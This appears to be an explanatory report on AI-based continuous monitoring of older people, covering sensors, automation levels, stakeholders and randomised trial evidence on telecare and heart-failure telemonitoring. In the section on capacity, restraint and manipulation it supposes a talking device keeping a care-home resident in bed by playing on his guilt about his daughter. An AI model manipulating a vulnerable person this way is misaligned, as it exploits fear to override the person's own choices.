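# Continuous physiological monitoring of older people by AI: when it helps, and when it becomes control or manipulation

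## How continuous monitoring of older people works

Continuous physiological monitoring is the repeated automatic measurement of bodily signals such as heart rate, breathing, sleep and blood oxygen. For older people, it happens mostly in private homes and care homes, usually alongside measurement of behaviour, such as when someone gets out of bed, how often they use the toilet and whether the front door has opened that day. Caretaker AI is software that uses these data to assess the person's condition, and then alerts others, gives advice or acts. The monitored person, whose body or behaviour the sensors measure, may neither have bought the system nor help run it.

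The familiar alternative, a pendant alarm, works only if its wearer presses the button. Continuous monitoring requires no action from the person, which is its main advantage for someone who has fainted or forgets the pendant. For the same reason, a person can be monitored for months without thinking about it.

### From a reading to a response

*AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a case in Wuxi, in eastern China, that went from a sensor alert to an ambulance call in 19 minutes. At 1:10 a.m. on 16 February 2026, a radar unit in an older woman's home registered that she had left her bed. A customer-service worker picked up the alert within three seconds, saw on a screen that the unit detected nobody nearby, and rang the woman three times without an answer. At 1:15 the worker rang her family, who went to the house. They called back at 1:26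 to say that she had slipped in the living room and had grazes. The worker called an ambulance at 1:29.

Monitoring starts with a sensor, such as one that sends out radio waves between 1 and 10 millimetres long, which pass through clothing and reflect off the body. Breathing and heartbeat move the chest slightly, and software separates the two rhythms in the returning signal.

Next, the system has to send the reading out of the room. In *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay*, a Canadian randomised trial, battery-powered sensors sent signals to a panel connected to the home's phone socket. The panel sent the data to a secure server, which passed them over the mobile network to a caregiver. Only the cameras needed an internet connection.

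Raw signals mean little to a relative, so software turns them into events. *Case report of early signs of aortic stenosis decompensation* describes one such conversion for a single patient with a narrowed heart valve. Motion sensors checked for movement every two seconds, and the researchers counted a bathroom visit if a bathroom sensor fired at least once in a 30-minute window, so two trips in quick succession could count as one. The number of bathroom visits shown on a family's app depends on definitions like this.

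The software then compares the event with the person's baseline, their usual pattern over an initial period. Sensara, a system of eight wireless sensors, sets its baseline after two weeks, according to the study protocol *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*. The software sorts departures from the baseline into categories, such as "ignore", "mention in the weekly report" or "urgent". The category determines who is notified, and people handle any response.

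In Wuxi, nobody knew until 1:26 that the woman had fallen. The radar had detected only that the bed was empty, and everything else came from the phone calls and the family's journey. The article does not report how many nights the same alert followed a trip to the kitchen for water, so the case illustrates the chain but is not evidence of how often it works.

### The devices

Most systems combine several of these. The vital signs they report are estimates, and their accuracy varies.

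- Wearables (watches, rings, wristbands, pendants) measure pulse, sleep and steps, and some detect falls, but only while the person keeps them charged and on. Agarwal (2026), in *Carely’s new wearable watches over aging parents so you don’t have to*, describes one that has no screen and alerts the family.
- Under-mattress pads pick up changes in pressure or vibration, from which software estimates breathing, heart rate and restlessness. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* describes a model that feeds the nurse-call system in care homes, so that night staff can check on residents without waking them.
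- Radar units map posture and movement in the dark and take no pictures. The wall-mounted Vayyar Care can flag a "long lie", when someone stays on the floor too long after a fall too gentle to set off an alarm, as Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home* explains.
- Motion and contact sensors (infrared detectors in rooms, switches on doors and fridges, smart plugs) record behaviour and leave physiology to other devices.
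- Cameras and 3D optical sensors capture the most detail and raise the strongest privacy objections.
- Microphones sit in smart speakers and talking companions, where the same part that takes a request can also record how someone sounds.

Everything on the list except the wearables is an ambient sensor: it belongs to the surroundings, and the person does not carry it.

### Three levels of AI

The simplest software compares a reading with a limit set in advance. In Luyang District of Hefei, a city in eastern China, a community worker gets a phone alert when a home has had no door activity for more than 24 hours. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that the scheme covers over 600 homes, mostly of people aged 80 or above who live alone, and produces around a dozen alerts a day, including smoke alarms. That is roughly one alert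 per home every seven weeks. Relatives, community workers and local officials share the follow-up.

Many recent monitoring systems still use rules or fixed thresholds. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) review 93 systems in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, which is due to appear next year. Of the 44 systems published since 2024, 24 used rules or thresholds and 13 relied on machine learning or other adaptive methods. In *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies*, Serban, Horrocks and colleagues (2025) propose a new rule-based algorithm for people who wander at night.

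A learned model replaces the chosen threshold with a pattern that software extracts from data. If a man has got up four times a night for years, a threshold of three would raise an alert every night, while a model of his own habits would raise one only if he got up seven times, or not at all. Guangzhou's civil affairs bureau builds a separate model for each household from smart water and electricity meters, without putting any sensor in the home. 林 and 乐 describe a case in which a meter registered two hours of continuous water use at the flat of a 76-year-old who lives alone. Staff telephoned and learned that the resident was staying with relatives, who went back and found a dripping tap. Holidays and hospital stays also set off alerts. Staff report the result of each check to the utilities, which use it to retrain the models.

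Machine-learning models are in everyday use, but the more ambitious predictions are at an earlier stage. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) studied three English councils whose platforms offer machine learning, adjustable rules or both. One council has more than 600 of these systems running at a time. The Canadian company CHAH, which still serves only a small group of private customers, tries to predict illness. *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* (Congdon, 2026) reports that CHAH is testing a combination of mattress temperature readings and toilet-flush counts to flag likely urinary infections. The company's founder says a nurse arrives within an hour to test for one. *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* describes a proof-of-concept model that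 uses motion sensors and a sleep mat to detect agitation in people with dementia.

The newest level uses language models, programs that read and write ordinary sentences. An agent built on one can plan several steps and use other software. In principle, it could detect a bad night in the data, ask the person how they feel, write to their daughter and book a nurse.

Existing systems do parts of this. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, had language models turn one older woman's watch, phone and home-sensor data into a daily summary for her and her son. The software first rewrites each data point as a plain sentence, then merges the sentences into hourly accounts and those into an account of the day. Mother and son kept up with the summaries for three months, which is encouraging, but they are only one pair, and the system described the data without initiating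 anything. In a university pilot in New Hampshire, a wheeled robot approaches a 59-year-old man with dementia several times a day to offer an exercise video or prompt him to eat lunch (ABC News, *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home*, 2026). ElliQ, a tabletop companion that starts conversations and gives reminders, is on the market, but Ragusa and colleagues point out that it is a consumer device not intended to detect or manage medical decline.

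Their review grades systems by what they are allowed to do rather than how they reason. At the lowest grade, a system only passes data along. At the next, it alerts or recommends and people act, and 67 of the 93 systems stop there. Another 22 either prepare or trigger an action under human supervision or, at the top grade, act within set limits without waiting for confirmation. Only four of the 93 had reached sustained real-world use, and all four only alert or recommend. In the papers reviewed, caretaker AI that acts on its own judgement is still limited to prototypes and pilots. The review covers English-language papers indexed up to April 2026, so it would miss a product that a company put on sale without publishing a paper.

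Part of the reason is technical. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) lists heavy computing costs, unstable reasoning over noisy sensor data, and hallucination, meaning fluent statements with no basis in the data. Ragusa and colleagues give equal weight to responsibility, because an alerting system leaves the last step to a person who can answer for it. They also note that a crude rule-based system that switches on household devices can have more authority than a sophisticated predictor whose output only appears on a dashboard. Someone choosing a product therefore needs to ask both how it interprets the data and what it can do before a person has checked.

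### Who takes part, and what each wants

People being monitored generally want to keep living at home and to have some say in how they come across. The woman in Li and colleagues' study objected to being described in a summary as having "remained mostly sedentary". Data from her watch and home sensors supported this description, but she walked her dog and worried that her son would picture her as someone who never went out.

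Relatives want reassurance from a distance. A family carer interviewed for *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults* said, "I bought a watch for my grandpa to monitor his heart rate." The readings go to the carer's phone. Care staff want early notice of trouble and fewer unnecessary rounds, but monitoring also gives them the new task of checking false alarms.

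The provider is the organisation that delivers care, such as a council, care home or home-care agency. English councils hope to get people out of hospital sooner, match care packages to actual need and delay the move into residential care. Agencies may also sell monitoring. Home Instead's *Meet Sensi, Your Virtual Care Companion* offers plug-in monitoring pods as round-the-clock cover alongside paid visits. The vendor makes or runs the technology and wants long-lasting contracts. In one of the English councils, the vendor also installs the sensors and answers urgent alerts, while families do the day-to-day watching. The payer may be the family, a council or the state, and wants the sensors to save more on later care than they cost. An English council is often both provider and payer, and the interests of these roles can conflict.

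The wishes of monitored people are the least documented part of continuous monitoring. Wherton and colleagues interviewed 51 staff and other professionals and 16 relatives or informal carers, but only three people who lived with the sensors.

### Why families and services buy these systems

The world had 1 billion people aged 60 and over in 2019 and will have 2.1 billion by 2050, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) page *Ageing*. Their share of the world's population will nearly double, from 12% in 2015 to 22% in 2050, according to WHO's *Ageing and health* (2025). China had more than 323 million people in this age group at the end of 2025, about 23% of its population.

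The paid care workforce has not kept up with demand. Across 31 mostly wealthy countries, the OECD counted an average of five long-term care workers per 100 people aged 65 and over in 2023, the same as in 2013. Norway has 13 and Greece 0.2. Low wages, physical and mental strain and insecure contracts make recruitment hard. Families fill much of the gap. OECD figures for 25 countries show that about one in eight people aged 50 and over provides informal care.

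HRSA's *Long-Term Services and Support* (2025), a brief from the federal health workforce agency, projects that demand for long-term care workers in the United States will grow by 40% between 2023 and 2038. It compares this with a forecast that employment of home health and personal care aides will grow by 17% in the decade to 2034, and concludes that supply may be lagging. The gap is smaller than those numbers suggest because they cover periods of different length. HRSA projects that demand for these aides will grow by about 25% from 2023 to 2033. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) estimates that services for elderly and disabled people will add 625,400 jobs by 2035, more than any other detailed industry, though the bureau's method does not forecast shortages.

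The vacancy rate in adult social care in England fell to 6.2% in 2025/26, the lowest in a decade (Peart, 2026, *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead*). About 96,000 posts are still empty on any given day, and the vacancy rate is around three times that of the wider economy.

Families are also buying monitoring systems. Kiplinger cites surveys by AARP, the American association for older people, in which the share of caregivers who use remote monitoring rose from 13% in 2020 to 25% in 2025. The shortage of carers explains the purchases better than proof that monitoring works. Wherton and colleagues found limited evidence of impact in the three councils and could not obtain the data for an economic analysis. Sensors help the available carers watch over more people, but someone still has to go and help a person who falls at half past one in the morning.

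### Capacity, restraint and manipulation

This report uses three terms to discuss how monitoring can go wrong. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. Restraint is any measure, with or without force, that stops a person from moving or acting as they wish. Manipulation is influencing a person by exploiting a vulnerability, such as fear, loneliness or forgetfulness, instead of offering reasons they could weigh and reject.

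A single bed-exit alert can involve all of them. In Wuxi, one brought a family to a woman on her living-room floor. In a care home, the same alert could send an aide to put a resident back to bed every time he gets up, and a talking device could keep him there by telling him how upset his daughter will be. He may have agreed to the sensor two years ago and no longer know it is there. The hardware is identical in each case, so anyone who buys, sets up or inspects such a system has to decide under what conditions watching someone's body for their own good serves them.

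## What trials show about whether monitoring helps

In the Wuxi call-out, the monitoring system worked as intended, but nobody can know what would have happened without the radar. The woman might have got herself up, or lain on the floor until a relative rang in the morning. To learn whether monitoring improves people's lives, researchers have to compare monitored people with similar people who get the same care but no sensors. The most reliable comparison is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the equipment, so the two groups are likely to start out alike in health, money and family support.

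Researchers have tested two kinds of monitoring. Activity monitoring follows behaviour in the home, while physiological telemonitoring sends bodily measurements, such as weight and blood pressure, to a clinical team. Many products now do some of both, so sellers of motion sensors can easily cite trials of blood-pressure cuffs as evidence for their products. The evidence for physiological telemonitoring is better, at least in heart failure.

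### Activity monitoring in ordinary homes

*Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (2025) reports a trial of a system much like those families now buy. The participants were 195 people aged 65 or over in Queensland, Australia, who lived at home with support from one of three care agencies. Researchers randomly assigned them either to continue as before or to have sensors as well. The sensors recorded movement, doors opening, temperature and humidity, and a pad under the mattress recorded sleep. Software turned the readings into scores for five activities, including dressing and preparing meals, and compared them with each person's baseline from the first 21 days.

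Agency staff aimed to check the scores every weekday. If someone's scores were unusual for two days in a row, staff phoned the person or emailed their case manager. Residents and relatives could also check the scores. This process can help staff notice that a person has stopped cooking, but it is too slow to be of much use to someone who has fallen. The agencies' incomplete logs list 284 decisions to contact someone, or about four for each of the 73 participants in the logs.

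The main measure was a questionnaire on care-related quality of life, which covers areas such as safety, dignity and social contact and is scored from -0.17 to 1. After six months the monitored group scored 0.045 higher (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.089), so the data fit reasonably well with a true benefit anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. When planning the trial, the researchers set 0.08 as the difference that would matter. At 12 months the gap was 0.031 (-0.014 to 0.076), a range that includes zero. Health-related quality of life, daily functioning and depression did not differ clearly between the groups at either point.

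The trial does not show whether the improvement lasted. The drop from 0.045 at six months to 0.031 at 12 months could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the improvement did not last, and suggest that the pandemic may have hidden it. They had sorted the surveys so that the six-month answers came from before Queensland's strict distancing rules of April 2020 and the 12-month answers from the months that followed, but both groups lived through the same restrictions.

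The lack of blinding and the missing data are bigger reasons for caution. Everyone knew who had the sensors, and people rated their own quality of life, so some of the gain may come from being pleased with the equipment and the attention. The analysis covers only 130 of the 195 people. Fifty-six withdrew, nine lost contact, and the researchers discarded some surveys because of their timing. Those with no follow-up answers had started out in poorer health or less able to manage everyday tasks, so the result applies best to the fitter participants.

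Many families buy sensors to put off a move into a care home. *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies' Influence on Home Care Clients' Ability* (Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues) tested whether they do in two Canadian provinces. The trial recruited 313 of a planned 480 pairs, each made up of an older person at risk of needing more care and a relative or friend who looked after them. All of the older people kept their usual home care, and a third also received a set of devices chosen to suit them, such as motion sensors, door contacts, pressure mats, fall pendants and cameras. Alerts about unusual events went to the relative or friend by text, email or phone. Health professionals heard about a problem only if that person told them.

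Over the following year, 10 of the 60 monitored people in Ontario (17%) moved into long-term care or were in hospital waiting for a place, compared with 27 of the 114 people without sensors (24%). A hazard ratio compares how fast an event happens in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio in Ontario was 0.7 (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.4), meaning that monitored people left home at a 30% lower rate. In Nova Scotia it was 1.1 (0.3 to 3.7).

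These intervals are too wide to rule out either benefit or harm. The Ontario figures are consistent with anything from a 70% cut in the rate of leaving home to a 40% increase, and the Nova Scotia figures with anything from a 70% cut to almost four times the rate. The intervals are wide because only 37 people in Ontario and at most 13 in Nova Scotia left home. If three or four of them had moved for an unrelated reason, such as a husband's stroke or a bed coming free, the ratios would be quite different.

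Researchers call such a result "not statistically significant". It does not show that monitoring makes no difference, though readers often take it that way. To show that, a trial would need a narrow interval close to 1. Donelle and colleagues call the Ontario figures a promising trend, but by the same reasoning the Nova Scotia figures would be a mild warning. The data are too limited to support either conclusion.

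Their findings on hospital use are also mixed. In Ontario, 31 of 37 monitored people visited an emergency department in the year before they joined, and 24 did in the year after. In Nova Scotia, average admissions among monitored people doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 a year, and emergency visits rose from 0.9 to 1.5. These before-and-after comparisons were not randomised, so something other than monitoring may have caused the changes. Admissions among unmonitored people in Nova Scotia also rose, from 0.3 to 0.5, so the sensors probably explain little of the rise in the monitored group's admissions. Emergency visits among the unmonitored people stayed about the same, though.

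Provincial officials told the researchers that some families use a hospital stay to get a care-home place sooner. The researchers add that relatives who can see more of a person's day may notice needs they had missed. If so, monitoring could increase the use of care by uncovering real problems, and buyers who expect savings should allow for that.

*Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75‑year‑olds* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025), a study in Berlin, had a larger comparison group but no randomisation. It followed 180 people who each received eight motion sensors, a necklace that detects falls and an emergency button. A social service checked the sensor data daily and offered help such as shopping and friendly phone calls. The researchers chose the comparison group of 708 people from insurance records, matching them to the participants by age, sex, care needs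 and recent use of doctors and hospitals.

After a year, the monitored group had 0.89 times as many emergency contacts as the matched group (0.62 to 1.28) and 1.23 times as many hospital stays (0.95 to 1.60). Costs were similar. Matching could not account for things insurers do not record, such as loneliness or worry about falling, and only 6% of the people invited replied. At the end of the year, the monitored people also reported poorer physical health and more fear of falling than at the start. The comparison group did not answer the same questions, and the participants were 82 on average and living through a pandemic, so the decline is not evidence against the equipment.

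The Berlin participants had little for the system to prevent. More than four in five had no officially assessed care need, and they averaged 0.6 emergency contacts over the year. Most did not use the social service beyond phone calls. Of the 1,897 alarms, 22 were emergencies in which someone needed help. None of the 14 alarms that followed irregular patterns in the sensor data turned out to be an emergency.

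### Telecare for people with dementia

Someone with dementia may leave the gas on, go out at night or forget what a pendant alarm is for, so sensors would seem more useful to them. For this reason, English councils have long supplied telecare, which combines alarms and sensors with a service that responds to them. An earlier large English trial, the Whole Systems Demonstrator, found no overall reduction in moves to care homes, but it did not specifically recruit people with dementia.

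*The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results of the ATTILA trial. Between 2013 and 2016, the researchers enrolled 495 people in 11 council areas who had dementia, or memory problems that suggested it. Everyone had an assessment of which devices might help. Half then received everything suitable, including reminders, safety sensors and a response service. The other half received only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and, if they needed one, a pendant alarm. The trial therefore compared full telecare with basic telecare, not with having no equipment.

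People with full telecare moved into care homes at 0.75 times the rate of the others, but they had started the trial slightly better at everyday tasks, and people who manage such tasks badly move into care sooner. After the researchers corrected for this, the hazard ratio was 0.84, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.12. Because 200 participants moved into care, this estimate is much more precise than the Canadian ones. It makes a large increase in care-home moves unlikely but leaves room for a moderate benefit, so the paper's statement that telecare does not seem to keep people at home longer is slightly stronger than the results support.

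Fewer people in the full telecare group than in the basic group moved because they could not manage everyday tasks (14 against 29) or because of wandering (5 against 13). But more moved because of worries about safety (12 against 4), which telecare is supposed to ease. Perhaps families worried more because alerts showed them how often the front door opened at night. With numbers this small, and several reasons to compare, the difference could also be due to chance.

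The researchers detected no savings from full telecare. The equipment cost £322 per person, compared with £214 for the basic set. Total spending on health and social care was £909 lower with full telecare, but the interval around that estimate ran from £5,336 lower to £3,345 higher.

By their own ratings, people with full telecare also had 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years over the two years than the basic group, equivalent to between five and six weeks in full health. Their carers' ratings showed no such gap. The groups also did not differ in how much their scores changed from the start of the trial, so they may have been unequal to begin with. This does not prove harm, but people's own ratings gave no sign that the equipment had made their lives better.

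The ATTILA trial found no benefit for carers either. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* (Davies, Brini and colleagues, 2020) compared relatives and other unpaid carers in the trial's two groups after 12 and 24 weeks, and found no difference in burden, anxiety or depression, even among carers who lived with the person they cared for. On average, these carers had started with only mild to moderate burden, so there was less to relieve. The researchers did not analyse later answers because about half of the carers were missing from the data by two years, many because the person they cared for had died or moved into care. It is still unknown whether telecare helps carers through the second year.

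ATTILA tested telecare as councils provided it, and the devices people received often did not match their assessed needs. A better-run service might help more, but a council that buys telecare is likely to get something closer to what the trial tested.

Monitoring companies also promise to reduce hospital admissions. *The effect of psychosocial and healthcare interventions on reducing hospitalization* (Connie Howard, Fernández‐Sanlés and colleagues, 2026) gathered 25 systematic reviews covering 77 studies of people with dementia. It has no category for sensor monitoring, so it can't settle whether monitoring works, but it does show how hard admissions are to reduce. There is strong evidence that case management, in which a named professional plans and coordinates a person's care, does not reduce them. Case management by phone or video does no better. Since a case manager is often the person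 who receives a monitoring alert, an earlier warning may not be enough to keep someone out of hospital.

The review found more promise in advance care planning, where people discuss their wishes for future treatment, and in adding a pharmacist to the hospital team. The evidence for both is limited. Neither needs a sensor, and a service with a fixed budget could reasonably consider them first.

### Physiological telemonitoring

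Heart failure is probably the best case for monitoring. When the heart pumps poorly, fluid builds up in the body, often over days. The patient gains weight, and pressure in the lung arteries can rise before they feel breathless. A nurse or doctor who sees these changes can adjust the patient's medicines before they need hospital care.

Ferreira and Muller (2026), in *Remote Patient Monitoring in Heart Failure*, combined the results of 59 randomised trials with about 23,000 participants. Monitored patients were 9% less likely to die during the trials (risk ratio 0.91, interval 0.84 to 0.99). A service would have to monitor about 104 people for a year to prevent one death. Admissions for heart failure fell by 22% (0.78, interval 0.71 to 0.86), or one fewer for every 18 people monitored for a year. Admissions for any cause hardly changed (0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03). People with heart failure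 also go into hospital for many problems that a daily weight reading will not prevent, such as a broken hip.

These are averages, and a particular programme may do better or worse. Ferreira and Muller estimate that the effect on heart-failure admissions in a new setting could range from a 41% reduction to a 4% increase. They rate the evidence on deaths as moderate certainty and the evidence on admissions as low certainty, partly because trials with disappointing results may not have been published. Their review also has limits. Two people carried it out, with partly automated screening and without direct access to Embase, a major medical database. It covers adults of any age, so the results may not fully apply to people in their eighties with several illnesses.

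Other recent reviews agree only in part. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* (2025) covers 32 trials with 13,294 patients, without pooling their results, and found inconsistent effects on deaths and readmissions. *Enhancing Heart Failure Management* (2025), which covers patients with implanted heart devices, is more favourable. In the seven trials that counted deaths from any cause, remote monitoring lowered the odds of dying by 17% (interval 4% to 28%).

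Ferreira and Muller define monitoring broadly, including implanted pressure sensors, scales and blood-pressure cuffs at home, and regular phone calls in which a nurse or an automated system asks about symptoms. They could not show that any of these works better than the others. A 2015 review they cite found fewer deaths with both phone support and home telemonitoring. It seems likely that a good part of the benefit comes from regular contact with people who can change the treatment, and that the sensor is one way to prompt that contact.

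There is much less evidence outside heart failure, but one trial of older people with several illnesses is encouraging. *Effectiveness of a home-based telesurveillance program in reducing hospital readmissions* (2023) describes eCOBAHLT, which enrolled 534 people who had just gone home from hospital. They were 80 on average and had at least two chronic diseases, most often including heart failure. Half received home sensors and devices that measured their vital signs. A remote team looked for early signs of worsening disease, and specialists in the care of older people advised the person's own doctor.

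Over the next year, 40.4% of the monitored group had an unplanned admission for a worsening chronic disease, against 48.7% of the others. That is one fewer person admitted for every 12 monitored. The published relative risk is 0.72, a 28% reduction, but these percentages give 0.83, a 17% reduction. The published figure is probably an odds ratio, which exaggerates the effect when an event is this common. A 17% reduction is still worthwhile, but the trial can't separate the effect of the sensors from that of the specialist advice, so a buyer who installs only the devices may not get the same result.

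Tele-ERA, an American trial in frail older adults with several illnesses, is the main reason not to assume that more measurement is safe. Patients sent in readings from home and answered questions about their symptoms. According to the summary in *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*, telemonitoring did not improve their mental quality of life and may have worsened their physical quality of life.

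More worryingly, the trial's main paper, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Telemonitoring in Older Adults With Multiple Health Issues* (Takahashi, Pecina and colleagues, 2012), reported that 14.7% of the telemonitored patients died within a year, compared with 3.9% of those receiving usual care. Hospital and emergency visits did not differ significantly. The trial had only 205 participants, with about 15 deaths in the telemonitored group and 4 in the other. It was not designed to compare deaths, and chance may explain part of the gap. Still, anyone who offers telemonitoring to very frail people should track deaths and serious illness, and not assume the programme is harmless because it only takes readings.

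### Why some trials succeed

When a person with heart failure gains two kilograms in three days, the signal has a fairly clear meaning, the condition is treatable, and a nurse or doctor can change a dose. But if a participant in the Queensland trial has a lower meal-preparation score for two days, she may be depressed, have flu, or be eating at her sister's. Somebody has to call and ask, and even then there may be nothing to treat.

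The trials also differed in how far the people receiving the data could act on it. In Canada the alerts went to relatives, who could visit, arrange more help or call an ambulance, but could not prescribe. Many were already stretched, and the Ontario carers reported giving more than 100 hours of care or support a week. In eCOBAHLT the readings went to clinicians, and the doctor in charge had specialist advice.

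Whether monitoring shows a benefit also depends on how likely people are to become seriously ill. Nearly half of the unmonitored people in eCOBAHLT went back into hospital within the year, so a programme that prevented one admission in six had a visible effect. The same programme might have had no measurable effect in the Berlin group, which had so few emergencies.

This explanation fits most of the results, but nobody has proved it. The trials differ in country, age group, equipment and year, and any of these might have affected the results. Tele-ERA does not fit well, since it collected bodily measurements from people with illnesses and still produced no benefit. Perhaps measurements from frail people with many conditions are hard to interpret, because a change in weight or pulse may have several causes that call for different treatments. A trial could test the importance of the response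 by giving everyone the same sensors and randomly assigning their alerts to go either to a relative or to a nurse who can change treatment.

This suggests it would help a family to work out, before buying a monitor, who will see a change in the readings and what that person will be able to do about it. If a daughter would see the change at work and could only worry, the trials offer little reason to expect that monitoring will improve her father's health. She may still value knowing that he is up and about, which is a legitimate reason to buy a monitor as long as he agrees and nobody presents it as medical protection.

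### Whom the evidence covers

Some trials excluded the people for whom monitoring is most often proposed. Smarter Safer Homes excluded anyone unable to give informed consent, for example because of severe cognitive impairment, and required good written English. The Canadian trial let a substitute decision-maker consent for someone who could not, but every participant needed a relative or friend willing to receive the alerts. This ruled out people without such a contact, for whom a sensor might be the only way a fall would be noticed. The Berlin study left out people with higher care needs. ATTILA comes closest to filling the gap, because its protocol, *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?* (Leroi, Woolham and colleagues, 2013), provided for people with and without the capacity to decide for themselves.

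In the Canadian trial, a technology company supplied and paid for the equipment, installed it and set up the alerts with each family. That help may have made the systems run more smoothly than they would for an ordinary customer. The main result was still not favourable, and the researchers took the data on care-home moves from provincial health records, which the company had no part in collecting. Public money paid for Smarter Safer Homes, though part of it came from the research agency whose scientists ran the trial. These ties don't discredit the findings, and any of these trials is a much stronger basis for a purchase than a vendor's unpublished figures with no comparison group.

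The pandemic damaged the Canadian trial more than the others. Lockdowns made families avoid hospitals and care homes. The researchers were counting moves into both, so they stopped following people at the end of February 2020. This kept lockdowns from distorting the results, but it made a small trial even less informative.

None of the activity-monitoring or telecare trials described here took place in a care home. Care home staff can reach a bedroom within minutes, which should make alerts more useful to them than to relatives who live across town. Residents are also frailer than people living at home, and one night worker may have to answer alerts from dozens of rooms. Results from private homes may therefore not apply to care homes, whether or not the trials found a benefit.

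None of these trials tested an AI agent either. The Queensland software compared daily scores with a personal baseline and left every decision to people. An agent might save staff an unnecessary call by first asking the woman with the low meal-preparation score how she was. But it might also reassure someone who needs a doctor, or send many more people to hospital with little benefit. Better software also cannot make up for a lack of treatment or for overworked nurses.

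A council or care provider that wants to try such an agent can use its rollout to test whether the agent helps, at little extra cost. Few services can install everything in the same week, so some people will have to wait. If the provider draws lots for the order and records admissions, falls, deaths and people's own view of their lives for everyone, it can fairly compare those who have the agent with those still waiting.

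## Choosing what to measure and checking the readings

The reasoning behind daily weighing in heart failure also applies to choosing other sensors. The buyer names the event they fear, works out how quickly someone would have to act, and looks for a device that detects the event in time. If several would do, the best choice is usually the one that reveals least about the rest of the person's life.

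### From a risk to a signal

Night-time wandering is the easiest case. If the danger is that a woman with dementia will walk into the street at 3 a.m., a contact switch on the front door detects her leaving and otherwise records only when people come and go. A bed sensor would warn earlier, but trips to the toilet would often set it off. *Contactless longitudinal monitoring in the home characterizes aging and Alzheimer's disease* (Soreq, Kolanko and colleagues, 2025) followed 83 people with Alzheimer's disease who had a pad under the mattress. They left their beds an average of 3.5 times a night, compared with 3.6 for other pad users of similar age and sex.

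The best way to detect falls depends on how long the person could safely lie on the floor. A long wait can lead to hypothermia, dehydration, pressure injuries and pneumonia, as Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*. A smart plug on the kettle will show by mid-morning that someone has not made tea, which may be enough for a fit 70-year-old. Someone who cannot get up alone needs help within minutes, so they need a wearable detector or a sensor in each room where a fall is likely.

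For heart failure, weighing the person each morning often gives early enough warning. Continuous pulse monitoring would expose much more of the person's life, and the trials do not show that it works better.

Infection is the hardest of these risks to match to a signal. One patient studied by Soreq and colleagues, an 83-year-old man with a urinary catheter, spent longer in bed when he had urinary infections, and his breathing rate rose after he caught COVID-19. But the researchers chose his case afterwards, already knowing when he had been ill, so we can't tell from it how often the same changes occur in someone who is well. It is better to start with a carer asking about symptoms and taking a temperature, though the pad's readings may be a reason to ask sooner.

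### How devices obtain pulse and breathing

Watches and rings shine light into the skin and measure how much comes back. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the small vessels, which changes how much light is reflected. Breathing also alters the signal slightly, so some devices estimate breathing rate from it. Movement disturbs the reading, and a loose strap makes this worse.

Skin tone may also affect readings, because melanin absorbs the green light that many watches use (Asif, AlSaafeen and colleagues, 2025, *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*). In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) describe earlier results as mixed and note that none of those studies had measured melanin. Their own study measured skin colour with an instrument, but in only 28 healthy adults. In *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy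 in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) tested four wrist devices on 58 people with medium to brown skin while they cycled. Neither study shows how well a watch works on a dark-skinned 85-year-old at rest.

Soreq and colleagues used the Withings Sleep Analyzer, a flat air-filled bag with a pressure sensor that goes under the mattress, beneath the sleeper's torso. Breathing moves the chest slowly, each heartbeat sends a small vibration through the mattress, and turning over causes much larger changes. Software separates these signals by frequency. A partner's movements travel through the same mattress and can interfere with the readings. The pad also contains a microphone for detecting snoring, which matters to anyone who chose a pad to avoid having a microphone in the bedroom.

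The main difficulty with radar is separating the heartbeat from breathing, which moves the chest much more and also produces weaker signals at multiples of the breathing rate. Someone who takes 15 breaths a minute produces one of these signals at 60 a minute, which might also be their resting pulse. *A Comprehensive Survey of Research Trends in mmWave Technologies for Medical Applications* describes methods for suppressing these signals. Larger body movements can mask both rhythms, and a second person in range adds more reflections.

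### How accurate the vital signs are

In *Reliable Contactless Monitoring of Heart Rate, Breathing Rate, and Breathing Disturbance*, Ravindran, della Monica and colleagues (2024) compared two pads and a bedside radar with sleep-laboratory equipment. The 35 participants, aged 65 to 83, each spent one night in the laboratory. All had the Withings pad, and about half also had the other two devices. In minute-by-minute comparisons, the pads' pulse readings were off by about two beats per minute on average. Breathing rates from all three devices were off by 1 to 1.6 breaths per minute.

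Whole-night averages were more reliable than single-minute readings. After allowing for each device's usual offset, most nightly breathing rates were within about two breaths a minute of the laboratory figure, while single-minute readings could be off by four or five. A rise from 14 to 15 on one night may mean nothing, but a rise from 14 to 18 that lasts several nights is worth a call. Because each person spent only one night in the laboratory, the study can't show how well the devices track one person's changes over weeks, which is what families mostly want them to do.

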